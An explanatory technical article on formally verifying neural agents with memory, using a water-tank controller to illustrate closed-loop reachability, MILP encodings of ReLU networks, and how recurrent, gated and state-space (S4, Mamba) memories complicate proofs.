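# Memory in neural agents: recurrent networks, state-space models and the difficulty of formal verification

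## Agents in a loop and what it means to verify them

A neural agent uses a neural network to choose a sequence of actions in an environment that responds to them. The function that chooses the actions is called the agent's policy, or controller. Some policies use only the current observation. Others, including recurrent networks and state-space models, also have a memory in the form of a hidden state, a vector of numbers carried from one step to the next. Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that an agent meets a stated requirement in every run its environment allows. Engineers want such proofs because a neural network can fail on an input almost identical to one it handles correctly, and such a failure can be dangerous in an aircraft or a vehicle. Memory often makes an agent more capable, but it also makes the proof harder.

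### The closed loop

A controller that refills a water tank is an example of an agent in a closed loop with its environment. The tank holds 10 units. At each step the controller reads the water level x and lets in an amount a. Consumers then draw off an amount w, between 1 and 2 units, so the next level is x′ = x + a − w. The level is the environment's state, the gauge reading is the agent's observation, and the inflow is its action. The new level produces a new reading, which leads to a new action.

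A very small neural network can serve as the policy here. It has two rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The policy is

a = ReLU(6 − x) − ReLU(3 − x).

It adds nothing when the level is 6 or higher, fills the tank to 6 when the level is between 3 and 6, and adds 3 units when the level is below 3.

The model does not fix the outflow. At a level of 5, the policy adds 1 unit, and the next level can be anything from 4 to 5. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, describe environments in the same way, with a transition relation that returns a set of possible next states for each state and action. This differs from randomness because the model assigns no probabilities to the outcomes. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of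 Complex Systems*, notes that one can treat such outside signals as the choices of an adversary. The verifier treats the outflow this way, so a requirement holds only if it is met under every possible sequence of outflows, however unlikely.

### Why an agent might need to remember

In the tank as described, the gauge shows everything the policy needs. Suppose instead that demand is heavy on some days and light on others, while the gauge still shows only the level. A memoryless policy then has to add the same amount at a reading of 5 on both kinds of day. A policy that stores its previous reading and last action can work out the demand by subtraction. If the gauge showed 5, the policy added 1, and the gauge now shows 4, then 2 units drained away, which means demand is heavy that day.

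An environment is partially observable when observations contain only part of the information in the underlying state. The latest observation and action are then not enough to predict what comes next, and the earlier history adds information. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a version of Battleship in which the player learns only whether the last shot hit. An agent that cannot remember where it has already fired will waste shots. Atari video games are a milder case. A single frame shows a ball's position but not its direction, and researchers usually treat four consecutive frames as enough. Since a full history grows with every step, an agent with a hidden state compresses it into a fixed-size vector, which the network updates with each observation.

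Whether a task rewards memory has to be tested, and a good score from a recurrent network is not enough to show that it does. Tao and colleagues call a task "memory improvable" if agents with more information about the state outperform agents with less, other factors being roughly equal. In a popular set of simulated-robot tasks that hide either positions or velocities, they found that recurrent agents with partial information beat memoryless agents with full information more often than not. This suggests that the type of network mattered more than the ability to remember. This matters for verification because a hidden state adds to what must be proved, even when the task does not need one.

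### Requirements on whole runs

A useful requirement usually concerns the course of a run rather than a single action. The standard language for such temporal specifications is linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed for the verification of programs in 1977. Its basic statements describe one moment. In the version that Hosseini and colleagues use, these are linear inequalities over the environment's state, such as "the level is below 10". The agent's hidden state does not appear in them, though one could add it. Four operators then place the statements in time:

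- *Next*: the statement holds one step from now. "At the next step, the level is at least 3."
- *Always*: it holds now and at every later step. "The level is always below 10."
- *Eventually*: it holds now or at some later step. "The level eventually falls to 6 or lower."
- *Until*: a first statement holds at every step before a second one becomes true, and the second does become true. "The level stays below 10 until it falls to 6 or lower." A run breaks this requirement if the level reaches 10 first, and also if the level never falls to 6.

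The operators can be nested. "Eventually, the level always lies between 4 and 6" means that the level at some point enters that range and stays there.

A bounded specification concerns a fixed number of steps. "Below 10 for the next three steps" is shorthand for four inequalities, one for the present step and one for each of the next three. "ψ until φ, within k steps" means that for some i between 0 and k, φ holds at step i and ψ holds at every step before it. Without such a limit, "always", "eventually" and "until" give unbounded specifications, which concern runs of unlimited length. A verifier may find a violation of "always below 10" by checking more and more steps, but it cannot prove the requirement this way without some further argument.

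In either case, an agent satisfies a specification only if every run from every permitted starting state satisfies it.

### Tests, proofs and reachable sets

Testing samples some of these runs. One failed test shows that the system violates its specification, but successful tests leave the remaining runs unexamined. Suppose a tester simulates the tank with outflows drawn uniformly between 1 and 2, and a fault appears only after ten successive outflows below 1.1. About one ten-step run in ten billion would reveal it. Deliberately searching for failures works better than random sampling, but it too has a poor record as a guarantee. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point to several defences against adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a network misclassifies. These defences seemed successful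 when published, but new attacks later defeated them.

A model checker is a program that explores all of a system's possible behaviour, which it can in principle do when the system has finitely many states. But the tank's level is a real number, so even one step from a range of starting levels involves infinitely many possibilities. Abate lists such continuous state spaces, randomness and nonlinearity among the features that generally rule out applying most model-checking tools directly.

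Verifiers of neural agents calculate with sets of states. The reachable set at a given step contains every state the system can be in at that step, and a safety proof shows that this set contains no unsafe state. Because the exact set can have a complicated shape, many methods compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the reachable set and may also contain states the system cannot reach. The simplest is a box, which gives each number in the state its own interval and ignores relations between the numbers. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe state, neither does the reachable set. Otherwise, the method returns "unknown", because the system may be unable to reach the unsafe states in the over-approximation.

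A verification method is sound if it never gives a wrong proof and complete if it always reaches an answer. Box calculations are sound but incomplete. An exact method can be both sound and complete, but it takes more computing time. Tjeng and colleagues applied theirs to a classifier of handwritten digits, with a fixed limit on how far each pixel could change. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exists for the rest. They note that under a time limit, even a complete verifier leaves some questions open, though it can answer more of them with a longer limit.

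### Checking a memoryless policy for one step

Suppose the tank starts at any level between 2 and 8. Is the level certain to lie strictly between 0 and 10 after one step?

A box calculation bounds each number in the network separately. The quantity 6 − x lies between −2 and 4, so the first ReLU outputs between 0 and 4. The quantity 3 − x lies between −5 and 1, so the second outputs between 0 and 1. Their difference, the inflow, appears to lie between −1 and 4, which puts the next level between 2 − 1 − 2 = −1 and 8 + 4 − 1 = 11. The result is "unknown". The calculation combines the fullest tank with the largest inflow, although this policy adds water only when the level is low.

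The exact calculation keeps track of that relation. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. For any one pattern of on and off, the whole network is a linear function. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that it consists of linear functions that each apply in their own region. The tank's policy has at most four patterns.

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Levels where this occurs | Inflow | Next level |
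|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2 to 3 | 3 | 3 to 5 |
| on | off | 3 to 6 | 6 − x | 4 to 5 |
| off | off | 6 to 8 | 0 | 4 to 7 |
| off | on | none | – | – |

The next level therefore lies between 3 and 7, and the requirement holds.

Listing patterns by hand soon becomes hopeless, since a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ of them. The usual remedy is to write the question as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must take whole-number values, and to leave the search to a solver. For a ReLU with input z, output y and known bounds l ≤ z ≤ u, where l is negative and u positive, Tjeng and colleagues use one yes-or-no variable δ, which is either 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

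y ≥ z,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ z − l(1 − δ),  y ≤ uδ.

If δ = 1, the first and third inequalities force y = z, and the second then requires z to be at least zero, so the unit is on. If δ = 0, the second and fourth force y = 0, and the first requires z to be at most zero, so the unit is off. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

To check the tank, the verifier writes these inequalities for both ReLUs and adds the ranges of x and w and the equation x′ = x + y₁ − y₂ − w. It then adds x′ ≥ 10, the negation of the property to be proved. Any solution would be a counterexample, a level and outflow that make the tank overflow. The solver finds that no solution exists, so no level and outflow in these ranges can make the tank overflow. A second program, with x′ ≤ 0 instead, proves the lower limit in the same way.

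For this approach, the environment must also have a piecewise-linear description. If the real dynamics are curved, the verifier can substitute a piecewise-linear model, but a proof about that model applies to the real system only if the model includes every behavior of the real system.

The bounds l and u strongly affect how long the solver takes. If l is at least zero the unit is always on, and if u is at most zero it is always off; either way the solver needs no yes-or-no variable for it. Tjeng and colleagues verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs partly because a large fraction of the units were stable in this sense over the small input regions they checked. When they instead computed the bounds over all valid images, the mean solving time on one digit classifier rose from 0.08 to 56.47 seconds. *SART* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce the number of yes-or-no variables, still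 starts from a version of the same constraints and the same division into units that are always on, always off or undetermined. An agent that may be in a wide range of states will tend to have more undetermined units, and so a harder program to solve, than a classifier facing small changes to one image.

### Given inputs and inputs that the agent brings about

Much of the research on neural network verification concerns a network on its own. For an image classifier, the problem is to check whether the label stays the same when the image changes within a permitted range. For a network with memory, it is to check whether the output stays the same when each step of a recorded sequence changes within such a range. These problems are open-loop, meaning that the network's outputs cannot affect its inputs. Hosseini and colleagues place several earlier methods for recurrent networks in this group.

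An agent's actions affect its later inputs. A proof about one recorded sequence of gauge readings is therefore too narrow, because a different outflow leads to different readings and then to different actions. A proof about every sequence of readings between 2 and 8 would have to cover sequences this tank cannot produce, such as a reading of 8 followed directly by a reading of 2, and it might fail because of them. It would also assume that the readings stay between 2 and 8, which is part of what needs proving.

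The loop also feeds approximation errors back into the calculation. In the tank, the true range of levels narrows from 2–8 to 3–7 after one step and 4–6 after two. The verifier's box starts with the same range but grows to between −1 and 11 after one step. The verifier must then treat all of those levels as possible readings, so the box grows to between −7 and 17 after the second. If the agent has a hidden state, the verifier must track it along with the state of the environment, so errors can also feed back through the agent's memory.

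## How feed-forward, recurrent and state-space controllers store the past

Neural controllers of every kind fit one description. At each step, the policy π takes an observation x and a hidden state h, and returns an action a and a new hidden state h′:

(a, h′) = π(x, h).

Hosseini and colleagues define neural agents in this form and treat a memoryless agent as the special case with no hidden state. Their definition covers gated cells and state-space models such as Mamba, but they experimented only with plain recurrent and feed-forward networks. The designs differ in what h contains and how the policy updates it.

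To calculate the latest outflow from the water tank, the policy needs to store only one number, the level just after filling, h′ = x + a. At the next reading, the outflow is the stored level minus the new one, h − x. This memory covers a single step. To learn whether demand has been heavy for weeks, the policy has to combine many outflows in a hidden state of fixed size.

### Windows and marks in the environment

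A feed-forward network computes its action from its current input alone, but that input can include past observations. The simplest way to include them is a window, which holds the last m observations. For example, the deep Q-network (DQN), an early agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error from rewards), used a window of four Atari frames (Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories*).

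A feed-forward controller can store the past in a buffer of the last m observations, kept outside the network. At each step, the new observation enters the buffer, the others move along one place, and the oldest drops out. A verifier has to treat the buffer as a hidden state, although this update is very simple. After m steps, an observation no longer has a direct effect.

The number of possible windows grows exponentially with their length. A gauge with 100 possible readings gives 100 million different windows of length four. *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade, 2025) shows that the complexity of learning general functions of a window also grows exponentially with its length. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists three alternatives to windows: an estimate of how likely each hidden situation is, a recurrent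 network, and an external memory.

An agent can use its environment as external memory. In the T-maze, a standard memory test, the agent sees a cue at the start of a corridor that tells it whether to turn left or right at the far end. If the corridor is wide enough, a feed-forward agent can walk along the left wall after one cue and the right wall after the other. Its position then stores the cue, provided the agent can see which wall it is following. *Learning What to Memorize* (2021) reviews several methods, including a more deliberate version of this in which the external memory is a binary string. If the agent writes the bits through its actions and reads them as observations, its network needs no hidden state. The verifier still has to track the bits as part of the environment's state.

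### Recurrent networks and gated cells

A plain recurrent network computes its new hidden state from the current input and the old hidden state:

h′ = σ(Wx + Uh + b).

Training sets the matrices W and U and the vector b. The function σ, often tanh or ReLU, acts on each number separately. Another layer then computes the action from h′. The input x may be the raw observation or the output of an earlier layer, and it often includes the agent's last action.

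The network carries information about the past forward through the matrix U. With a single hidden unit, and ignoring σ, each step multiplies an old input's contribution by the same weight u. After 20 steps, the contribution shrinks to about a millionth of its original size if u is 0.5 and grows more than 3,000-fold if u is 1.5. The same multiplication affects gradients, the derivatives that the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights. Early events therefore tend to have either almost no influence on learning or far too much, a problem called vanishing and exploding gradients.

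Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory (LSTM) in 1997 to deal with this problem. It carries two vectors, a cell c that holds the long-term content and an output h, so its hidden state in the general sense is the pair of them. In its usual modern form, with s for the logistic function, which gives values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ for multiplication entry by entry, the update is

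f = s(W₁x + U₁h + b₁)  (forget gate)
i = s(W₂x + U₂h + b₂)  (input gate)
o = s(W₃x + U₃h + b₃)  (output gate)
g = tanh(W₄x + U₄h + b₄)  (candidate content)
c′ = f ⊙ c + i ⊙ g
h′ = o ⊙ tanh(c′).

The forget gate sets how much of the old cell value remains, the input gate sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate sets how much of the cell the rest of the network receives. The cell's value stays unchanged when f = 1 and i = 0, and the candidate replaces it when f = 0 and i = 1. A T-maze agent can write the cue into its cell at the start and keep the forget gate close to 1 along the corridor.

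The gated recurrent unit (GRU), from 2014, does a similar job with one vector and two gates:

z = s(W₁x + U₁h + b₁)  (update gate)
r = s(W₂x + U₂h + b₂)  (reset gate)
g = tanh(W₃x + U₃(r ⊙ h) + b₃)
h′ = (1 − z) ⊙ h + z ⊙ g.

The update gate sets the balance between old and new content. The reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate g. Agents need to overwrite information as well as keep it, since a tank policy that never revises its estimate of demand is of little use once demand changes. According to *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most research on memory for such agents has focused on retention.

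In both the LSTM and the GRU, the gates depend on h. The update therefore multiplies one function of the old state by another, which makes it nonlinear in that state. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, contrast these cells with the minGRU, a simplified unit whose gate depends only on the input. If k is a number computed from x, the minGRU update is

h′ = (1 − s(k))h + s(k)Wx.

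For any given input, this is linear in h. State-space models have the same property, although their designers reached it from control theory.

### From a continuous system to an update rule

A state-space model starts from a linear differential equation for a hidden state that changes continuously in time:

dh/dt = Ah + Bx,  y = Ch.

Here y is the output. If the hidden state h is a single number and A = −λ for some positive λ, then h decays towards zero at rate λ when there is no input. Under a constant input x, h approaches Bx/λ, where decay and input balance.

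An agent receives observations at separate steps, so the model needs a rule for getting from one step to the next. The derivation of such a rule is called discretisation. Suppose that a step lasts for a time Δ and that x stays constant throughout. The solution of the equation at the end of the step is

h′ = e^(−λΔ) h + (∫₀^Δ e^(−λ(Δ−τ)) dτ) Bx.

The integral equals (1 − e^(−λΔ))/λ. Writing ā for e^(−λΔ) gives

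h′ = āh + (1 − ā)(Bx/λ).

This rule is the zero-order hold. Humphries and Midgley (2026) point out in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* that each step takes a weighted average of the old state and the level the input is driving it towards. A longer step puts more weight on the input.

Other rules approximate the same equation. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out which models use which rule. The table gives the rules for one hidden number, with their values for λ = 1 and Δ = 1 in brackets. S4, from 2021, made this family of models widely known. S4D and S5 are simpler successors, and Mamba followed in 2023.

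| Rule | Factor on the old state | Factor on Bx | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapezoidal | (1 − λΔ/2)/(1 + λΔ/2) (0.33) | Δ/(1 + λΔ/2) (0.67) | S4 |
| Zero-order hold | e^(−λΔ) (0.37) | (1 − e^(−λΔ))/λ (0.63) | S4D, S5 |
| Exponential-Euler | e^(−λΔ) (0.37) | Δ (1) | Mamba, Mamba-2 |
| Exponential-trapezoidal | e^(−λΔ) (0.37) | κΔ on the current input, (1 − κ)Δe^(−λΔ) on the previous one (0.5 and 0.18 for κ = ½) | Mamba-3 |

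The differences can be large when λΔ is large. In the bracketed example, a constant input with Bx = 1 should bring the state to 1. The trapezoidal rule and the zero-order hold both do so, but the exponential-Euler rule brings it to 1.58. Training can compensate with a smaller B, so the difference need not harm the model, but it matters in a proof about the model. Lahoti and colleagues note that the original Mamba paper gives the zero-order hold while the released code uses the exponential-Euler rule, so a verifier has to encode the rule used in the code.

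A complete layer adds nonlinear functions around this update. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, define a general layer by

h′ = gate(x)·h + inc(x),  z = φ(h′, x),

where gate(x) is a matrix, inc(x) is what the input adds, and φ is a nonlinear function, in their case a feed-forward network. A model usually stacks several layers, each with its own hidden state and with the output z of one layer as the input of the next. Each layer is linear in its own old state, but the stack as a whole need not be, because a change in the first layer's state passes through φ before it reaches the second.

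Such a model may also store the past outside the recurrence. Mamba and Mamba-2 apply a short convolution, a weighted sum over the last few inputs, before the update. In the models that Xie and Alanwar tested, the convolution spans four inputs, so an agent with this design would also have to store the previous three between steps. Mamba-3 drops the convolution, but its update uses the previous input term, so the model must store that term.

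### Decay factors and time constants

With no further input, a decay factor a leaves a fraction aⁿ of the state after n steps. A factor of 0.9 keeps about 12% after 20 steps, and 0.999 keeps 98%. Xie and Alanwar describe a unit's memory by its time constant, about 1/(1 − a) steps, after which a little over a third of the state is left.

| Decay factor | Time constant (steps) | Left after 20 steps | Left after 75 steps | Weight on each new input |
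|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 12% | 0.04% | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 82% | 47% | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 98% | 93% | 0.001 |

The last column applies when the unit takes a weighted average, as under the zero-order hold. It shows that a unit with a longer memory responds more slowly to change. Suppose the outflow from the tank rises from 1 to 2 and stays there. After 20 steps, a unit with a decay factor of 0.9 has covered 88% of the change, but a unit with 0.999 has covered only 2%. State-space models therefore contain many units with different decay factors, and the output layer can combine fast and slow ones.

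Eberhard and colleagues studied the simplest memory of this kind, which they call a memory trace. It is a running average of the observations, z′ = az + (1 − a)x, with the same a for every entry. They proved that under mild conditions, including that a is rational, no two different finite histories have the same trace, so in principle the trace preserves everything. But if two histories agree on their last m observations, and each observation is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, their traces are at most √2·aᵐ apart. For a = 0.9 and m = 75, that is about 0.0005. A network whose output must differ by 1 between the two histories would have to magnify this difference about 1,900 times. Even so, their T-maze agent could handle considerably longer memory requirements with traces than with a window.

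### Fixed and selective coefficients

In S4 and S5, the coefficients stay constant after training, so the layer's state decays at the same rate whatever the observation. An encoder in front of the layer can turn an irrelevant observation into a zero input, but it cannot slow the decay of information already in the state.

Mamba is selective, meaning it computes Δ, B and C from the current input. A large Δ makes the old state fade quickly and gives the input more weight, while a small Δ leaves the state almost unchanged. With λ = 1, a step of Δ = 5 keeps less than 1% of the old state, and a step of Δ = 0.001 keeps 99.9%. In the T-maze, a selective agent can use a large Δ at the cue and Δ = 0.001 in the corridor, so about 93% of the signal survives 75 steps. It can also clear the memory at once when a new cue appears.

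This comes close to a gated cell. Mamba obtains Δ from a number k, itself computed from the input, through the function softplus(k) = ln(1 + eᵏ). With λ = 1, the decay factor is

e^(−Δ) = 1/(1 + eᵏ) = 1 − s(k).

If B is also 1, the zero-order hold becomes h′ = (1 − s(k))h + s(k)x, which has the form of the minGRU. Humphries and Midgley credit this result to Mamba's designers, Albert Gu and Tri Dao. A selective model can therefore control what it keeps based on the current input, but a single layer, unlike an LSTM or a GRU, cannot also base this on its own memory.

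Whether a layer's coefficients are fixed or selective affects which proof methods can be used. Fixed coefficients are constants after training, so a fixed layer surrounded by ReLU networks is piecewise linear and fits the mixed-integer encoding used for the tank. A selective layer multiplies the old state by a function of the current observation. Both factors vary in a closed loop, and their product is not piecewise linear, so the verifier has to approximate it. Gated cells raise the same problem.

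### Real and complex decay factors

A real factor between 0 and 1 can only shrink the state. A complex factor ρe^(iθ) shrinks it by ρ and also rotates it through the angle θ. In real numbers, the unit is a pair, and each step multiplies the pair by

ρ × [cos θ, −sin θ; sin θ, cos θ],

where the semicolon separates the rows of the matrix. Rotation is useful for keeping track of cycles. If θ is a seventh of a full turn, the pair points in its original direction again after seven steps, which would suit a tank whose demand follows a weekly pattern.

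S4 and S5 use complex factors. *TIDES* (2026) compares the Mamba family and reports that Mamba and Mamba-2 use real factors, and that Mamba-2 has only one decay rate for each group of channels. Lahoti and colleagues explain that complex numbers had not improved language modelling. They brought complex factors back in Mamba-3, with an angle that depends on the input, because real positive factors fail at some simple tasks that require tracking a changing state.

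One such task is parity, in which the model reads zeros and ones and must report whether the number of ones is odd. If the memory rotates 180° at every one and stays still at every zero, its direction shows whether the count is odd or even. Lahoti and colleagues trained models on short sequences and tested them on longer ones. Scaled accuracy was 100% for Mamba-3, 0.9% for Mamba-2 and 2.3% for Mamba-3 without the rotation. The tests used sequences of symbols, with no environment that responded to the model.

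### What a linear memory can represent

The ideal memory for an agent that has to infer a hidden situation from noisy evidence is its belief, the probability of each possible state given everything it has observed and done. Bayes' rule updates this belief nonlinearly. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless found conditions under which a memory with a linear update can track the belief exactly or almost exactly.

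One of their examples has two hidden states. The system switches from one to the other at nearly every step, and a sensor identifies the current state correctly 90% of the time. Suppose first that the switch never fails, and let d be the logarithm of the odds in favour of state 1. A switch turns d into −d, and a sensor reading then adds or subtracts ln 9, since a reading is nine times as likely in one state as in the other. The exact update is

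d′ = −d ± ln 9,

which is linear in d. After three readings that fit the alternation, starting from even odds, the agent can be sure of the state at odds of 729 to 1. The old evidence has a factor of −1, so it changes sign at every step and never fades. A real factor between 0 and 1 cannot do this.

If the switch sometimes fails, old evidence can become misleading and the exact update is no longer linear. Zhao and colleagues multiply the old evidence by 1 − δ and the new evidence by δ, so that mistakes eventually fade. They proved that if irregular steps have a small probability of order ε, and δ shrinks with ε at a suitable rate, the long-run chance of naming the wrong state is of order ε log(1/ε), the same order as for the best possible nonlinear method. The more predictable the environment, the closer the magnitude of the factor on old evidence should be to 1. If the next state is completely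 random, memory doesn't help. When the agent's actions affect the transitions, the coefficients must depend on the action, so this construction needs a time-varying memory. The theorems cover environments with finitely many states and nearly deterministic transitions, which leaves out many noisy physical systems.

They also trained agents in RingWorld, a ring of 12 positions with four beacons. The agent sees only which beacon seems strongest and has to stay at the goal while avoiding traps. Each move has a 5% chance of overshooting and a 5% chance of slipping. Agents with a hand-built linear memory of 12 numbers quickly reached good returns. An S5 layer trained from scratch needed 256 hidden numbers to match a trainable version of the 12-number memory, and still did worse than the hand-built one. Training can therefore produce a hidden state much larger than the task requires.

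### Why linear updates can train in parallel

Suppose a layer updates its state by h′ = ah + u, where a and u may change from step to step but depend only on the inputs. Two consecutive steps combine into one step of the same form:

h₂ = a₂(a₁h₀ + u₁) + u₂ = (a₂a₁)h₀ + (a₂u₁ + u₂).

Two numbers, a₂a₁ and a₂u₁ + u₂, describe both steps together. One processor can combine steps 1 and 2 while another combines steps 3 and 4. The next round joins these pairs into blocks of four, and so on. For a sequence of 1,024 steps, ten rounds give the final state and a similar number of further rounds give the intermediate states, whereas a sequential calculation takes 1,024 rounds. Diagonal matrices keep the products quick to compute when the state has many dimensions. Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 also divide the sequence into chunks and, within each chunk, replace the recurrence with matrix multiplications, which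 graphics processors perform very quickly.

Two steps of a plain recurrent network give tanh(u₂ + w·tanh(u₁ + wh₀)), which does not simplify to a single tanh of a linear function, so the formula grows with every step. In an LSTM, the gates at each step depend on the previous state, so the computer must finish one step before it can begin the next.

The shortcut requires all the inputs to be available at the start. They are when an algorithm trains on recorded episodes, but an acting agent receives its next observation only after it has acted. Smirnov and Gu (2025) measured both situations in *RLBenchNet*. Averaged over nine tasks, Mamba processed 2,734 environment steps per second during training, against 604 for an LSTM and 701 for a GRU. To compute a single action, Mamba took 1.30 milliseconds, compared with 1.01 for the LSTM and 0.97 for the GRU. Like an acting agent, a closed-loop verifier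 cannot take the later inputs as given.

### Memory architectures in trained agents

Recurrent memory came to deep reinforcement learning soon after DQN. In 2015, Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone replaced DQN's stack of four frames with LSTM layers that received one frame at a time. According to Bhethanabhotla and colleagues, their deep recurrent Q-network matched DQN's performance and was more robust when observations were incomplete. Other agents keep their memory in a world model, a learned simulation of the environment that they use for planning. Dreamer, a leading example, uses GRU cells for this, and Recall2Imagine uses S4 to remember for longer. If the policy reads the world model's state, that state is part of the agent's memory, so the proof has to include it.

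Later policies used state-space models such as S5. In *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an S5 agent attempted the hard versions of five tasks from POPGym, a set of partially observable environments. It scored 0.91 on a task that requires repeating an earlier observation, 1.0 on balancing a pole without seeing velocities, and 0.28 on the same balancing task with added noise. A trial took three minutes, compared with two hours for the benchmark's original GRU runs on different hardware. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024) also used S5 as the agents' memory and trained them with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm.

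Smirnov and Gu made one of the broader comparisons. They trained agents with PPO and changed only the network, keeping the numbers of parameters roughly equal. In their Memory-S11 task, the agent sees an object near the start, crosses a grid world and must choose the matching object at the end. They reduced its field of view from 7 × 7 cells to 3 × 3 to make memory more important. In two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander), they removed all velocities from the observations. The comparison included Transformer-XL and a gated version of it, GTrXL, which look back at stored representations of earlier steps. These are the mean final returns:

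| Network | Memory-S11 | CartPole | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, current observation | – | 49 | 17 |
| Feed-forward, last four observations | 0.49 | 459 | 190 |
| LSTM | 0.51 | 485 | 124 |
| GRU | 0.49 | 449 | 205 |
| Mamba | 0.49 | 273 | −313 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.96 | 434 | 43 |
| Transformer-XL | 0.88 | 282 | 245 |
| GTrXL | 0.93 | 306 | 237 |

The two control tasks need only a short memory, because an agent can estimate a velocity from two successive positions. A window of four observations is enough for a good score on both. On Memory-S11, an agent that guesses scores about 0.5, and only Mamba-2 and the transformers did much better. The poor results for the original Mamba are hard to interpret because Smirnov and Gu did not reset its hidden state between episodes, so information could leak from one to the next. They also did little tuning for individual tasks. The scores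 varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 182 for Mamba-2 on LunarLander.

Other comparisons favour the older cells. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) compares memories on five Atari games. The LSTM had the best scores and the shortest running time, with Mamba and a transformer marginally behind on score. The agents trained on sequences of only 160 steps, so there was less to gain from parallel computation than with the very long texts used to train language models. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025), the agent controlled a simulated walker whose observations flickered. Replacing the GRU with a transformer or an S4D model lowered performance in every case, and training collapsed when both of the agent's learned components used one of these replacements.

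Bhethanabhotla and colleagues tested a different kind of recurrent cell on tasks from the benchmark of Tao and colleagues. Its update is h′ = σ(Uh + Vx), where the hidden state is complex and U is a unitary matrix, which rotates a vector without changing its length. The function σ can shrink the entries but does not change their angles. In RockSample, a rover uses a sensor that becomes less reliable with distance to decide which rocks are worth collecting. On an 11 × 11 grid, the GRU agent levelled off at a return of about 12, and the best unitary cell reached roughly twice that. The GRU did about as well as the new cells on a T-maze with a corridor of 75 steps (the benchmark's original has 10), so a gated cell can evidently retain one bit over that distance.

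Their largest gains came in Craftax, a survival game in which they hid the player's inventory. That result is weaker evidence because they could not reproduce the benchmark's published scores for the game. On most of the other tasks, they also tuned the training settings for the new cells but used the benchmark's settings for the GRU.

Across these studies, the ranking changes with the task, the training method and the amount of tuning, and none establishes a best architecture for agents. A designer who wants a proof can therefore often choose a memory that is easier to analyse. On CartPole without velocities, the four-observation window scored 459 and the LSTM 485, with standard deviations of 29 and 27, so using the window would lower the score only slightly. On Memory-S11, the same window did no better than guessing, and the designer would have to accept a longer-lasting memory.

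## Why hidden state changes what has to be proved

A controller with long-lasting memory can act differently in two situations that look the same from outside. A proof about such a controller therefore has to cover the contents of its memory as well as the state of its environment, even if the requirement concerns only the environment.

### From states to joint states

Take the water-tank policy that stores the level just after filling, so that h − x is the latest outflow. Suppose it tops the tank up to 4 units plus that outflow:

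a = ReLU(4 + (h − x) − x).

At a reading of 5, this policy adds nothing if h is 6 and adds 1 unit if h is 7. The next outflow is between 1 and 2, so the next level is between 3 and 4 if h is 6 and between 4 and 5 if h is 7. With a memoryless policy, the current level is enough to work out every possible next level, but here h is also needed because the action depends on it.

The joint state is the pair (x, h), the environment's state together with the agent's hidden state. It is enough to determine which pairs can come next, because it determines the action, the action determines the possible next levels, and the update rule gives the next h. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (Meuleau, Kim and colleagues, 2013, first presented in 1999) states the matching result for random environments and controllers with finitely many memory states. In that setting, the sequence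 of pairs is a Markov chain, which means that the probabilities for the next pair depend only on the current pair.

The requirement "the level is always below 10" still constrains only x. It permits every joint state with x below 10, whatever the value of h. That set is too large to serve as a proof because it contains the pair x = 5, h = 20, from which the policy adds 14 units and the tank overflows. No history of filling and draining produces that pair, but the verifier has to exclude it because the requirement does not.

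The smaller set of all pairs with 2 ≤ x ≤ 8 and 1 ≤ h − x ≤ 2 works. From any of these pairs, the level after filling is between 5 and 8, so the next reading is between 3 and 7. The new difference h′ − x′ is the new outflow, which also lies between 1 and 2. A set like this, which contains every starting state and which no step can leave, is called an inductive invariant. It proves that the level always stays below 10, provided the memory starts 1 to 2 units above the level. The proof needs this condition on h even though the conclusion is only about x.

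### Numbers without a meaning

The condition 1 ≤ h − x ≤ 2 was easy to find because a person designed this memory and h is a water level. Training produces hidden numbers with no units or labels, and their scale is arbitrary. In a linear memory, we can multiply a hidden number and everything the inputs add to it by 1,000, and divide the weights that read it by 1,000, without changing how the agent acts. Any range a verifier had assumed for that number would then be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

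Researchers have tried to work out what trained memories represent. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) compares hidden states with co-states, quantities from optimal control that measure how sensitive the future cost is to small changes in the state. On a nonlinear stabilisation task, most hidden states of agents trained only on reward held no more co-state structure than a linear formula could extract from the environment's state. Adding a training objective raised nearly all of them above that level. This result covers one possible meaning and one task, but it suggests that a designer who wants interpretable memory has to train for it.

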